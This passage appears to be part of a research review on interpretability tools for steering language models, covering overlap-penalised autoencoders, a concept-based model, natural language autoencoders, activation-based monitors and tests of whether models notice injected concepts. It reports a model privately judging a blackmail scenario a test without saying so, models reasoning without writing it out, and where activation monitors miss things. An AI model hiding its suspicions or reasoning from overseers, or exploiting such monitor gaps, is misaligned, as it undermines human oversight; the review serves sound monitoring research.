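Reducing the overlap between features could also reduce side effects, because steering along one feature moves the residual stream along every feature that is not perpendicular to it. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) trained an autoencoder with a penalty on this overlap. They then fixed the features' directions and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B with the autoencoder inserted at one layer, so that all information at that layer had to pass through it.

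Their theory compares the output after a perfectly isolated change to one feature with the output after a real one. In a simplified model, the average squared difference is at most

½ · ‖A‖² · (d − 1) · μ · (Kσ² + δ²)

where A converts features into outputs, d is the number of features, μ the average squared cosine between two of them, K the number active at once, σ² the variance of their activations and δ the size of the push. Halving every cosine divides this limit by four. Doubling the push multiplies the part due to steering by four.

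The overlap between features cannot reach zero, because the autoencoder has 65,536 features and the model's residual stream has only 2,304 dimensions. Even in the best arrangement, the typical cosine between two features would be about 0.02. The 200-unit push the researchers chose for their experiments would then typically move the stream about 4 units along any other feature.

Miller and colleagues tested the method by swapping names in math problems. They found features for 12 male first names and replaced one with another in 30 problems, giving 3,960 combinations. With the strictest penalty, the correct new name appeared in about 74.9% of the solutions, compared with 62.2% without the penalty. The model solved about as many problems either way.

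The evidence that the interventions were more isolated is weaker. One test measured how much of the original solution reappeared, in the same order, after the change of name. The strictest penalty raised this share from 76.3% to 77.3%, but two milder ones lowered it to 74.6% and 73.0%. Comparing the features active in the two solutions gave similarly mixed results.

Names are also an easy case because they do not affect the answer to a math problem. Honesty or caution should affect many decisions, so a test would have to distinguish the proper effects from the unwanted ones. Even if features were perpendicular, later layers could still create unwanted links between opinions that the model has learned to associate, such as Claude 3 Sonnet's answers on abortion and immigration.

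In one demonstration, Miller and colleagues replaced the feature for "Mike" with one that was active on texts about aquariums. The model rewrote the arithmetic problem to be about "Aquaman" and still reached the correct answer. Hardly anyone would have predicted "Aquaman" from the feature's aquarium label.

### Models built to predict through named concepts

All these methods add an explanation to a model trained without one. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that such explanations are unreliable because nothing in training ties them to the model's computation. They cite a finding that randomised versions of sparse autoencoders matched fully trained ones on some tests of detecting and editing concepts. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a model that makes its predictions partly through named concepts.

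To train it, the researchers built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, each with a label, a description and typical words, and used it to annotate over a trillion tokens of text. A concept module sits between the main part of the network and the final step that scores each possible token. The score of token y is

score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the residual, the part that no concept accounts for. Suppose the score of "relax" is 2.3, of which calm contributes 1.5, medicine 0.5 and the residual 0.3. Doubling the contribution of calm raises the score to exactly 3.8, and a developer can work this out without running the model again. In an ordinary transformer, the effect of a push in a middle layer depends on everything the later layers do with it.

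The design modestly reduces performance. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training.

The exact sum shows whether a concept's variable contributes to the prediction and by how much, but not whether the variable's meaning matches its label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable for sports that also carries information about gender. Its numerical contribution would be correct, but a developer who turned up "sports" would also turn up the hidden information. The sum also does not explain the residual or how the main part of the network computes each concept's value. Madsen and colleagues state that they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

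The calculation covers one prediction at a time, so the effect on a full reply still has to be measured. The method also requires edits to stay within the range of values seen in training. Under that rule, clamping a feature at ten times its recorded maximum would not be a valid test of what the feature does.

### Translating activations into text

A fixed list of features or concepts cannot describe a change that nobody put on the list. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a method from Anthropic that describes activations in ordinary sentences. It uses two modified copies of the model. The first receives an activation h and writes an explanation z. The second receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

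‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* points out, nobody can check directly whether an explanation is accurate, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Accurate reconstruction serves as a substitute. The trained versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 so that the explanations would start out readable. They then tested whether the explanations had become a private code. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French hardly reduced reconstruction accuracy, which suggests that the information was in their ordinary meaning.

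The method was useful in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

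The explanations also revealed suspicions that the model did not express. In one run of the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail and did not mention a test in its written reasoning, but an explanation described the situation as constructed to manipulate the model. Changes intended to make the model more or less suspicious shifted the level of suspicion in the explanations in the expected direction. A developer could use the same method to check whether increasing calm also affects a model's belief that someone is testing it, which the emotion experiments did not determine.

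Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations causally affected the output by editing them. In one test, the model was writing a couplet that it planned to end with "rabbit". They changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from each version, and steered with the difference. This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were strange. In another test, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation changed whether the model picked an odd or an even number, and did so more effectively than a random vector.

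*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides further evidence that the explanations contain information the model does not give when asked. It tested how well Qwen3-8B could judge a blogger's age group, a book's historical period and a writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model did better when given explanations of four to eight of its own activations than when given the original text.

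The main weakness is that the explanations often contain false claims about the text. For example, an explanation of a passage on Korean history might name a source the passage never mentions. General themes were more often correct than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often correct than isolated ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check claims about the input, but they could not check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way, and developers most need to rely on the latter. Strong steering may make the explanations less reliable, because the training activations came from ordinary text and a steered activation may resemble none of them.

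### Monitors based on internal activity

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that any monitor that reads text can also read these explanations. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to explain networks fully towards safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

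Written reasoning is becoming less informative, which is one reason for the change. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more of that reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

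In tests for unexpressed suspicion, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both about designing evaluations. If the same rate held across a million sessions, a monitor would raise 40,000 alarms, which people or other tools would have to sort. False claims about details could add to that number, and the monitor could miss anything in the 20% to 40% of variation that the explanations fail to recover. The tools are better suited to suggesting what to investigate. Anthropic used them this way in its audit, then confirmed the suspicions by other means, such as inspecting training data.

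### Whether a model notices an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether a steered model could report the intervention itself. Anthropic added a concept's vector to a model's activations, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. In one successful case, the vector was for text in capitals, and the model said that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting.

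Even at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept only about 20% of the time. Steering that was too weak usually went undetected, while steering that was too strong made the model incoherent or led it to describe things that were not there. A model can therefore report a concept only within a limited range of strengths, which need not match the range in which the concept changes behaviour.

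A model's report that it notices nothing is almost no evidence that its behaviour is unchanged. A correct report is more informative, but it shows only that the model detected the concept, not that the concept had the intended effect on other tasks or that nothing else changed.

### Claims, tools and remaining gaps

| Claim | Tools that can test it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The direction responds to the concept | Scored labels; probes tested on new data; natural language autoencoders | Labels can describe spelling or context instead of the concept, and explanations can invent details |
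| The model uses the direction | Swaps of naturally occurring values; exact sums in models with built-in concepts | Swaps may work only partly, and an exact contribution can have an incomplete label |
| Turning it up has the intended effect | Behavioural tests at the planned strength; steered text read back through an autoencoder | The effect can change with the strength, the prompt and the length of the conversation |
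| Nothing else important changed | Broad behavioural tests; feature comparisons; nearly perpendicular features; monitors of internal activity | Rare effects and concepts missing from the tools can go unnoticed, and no test covers every situation |
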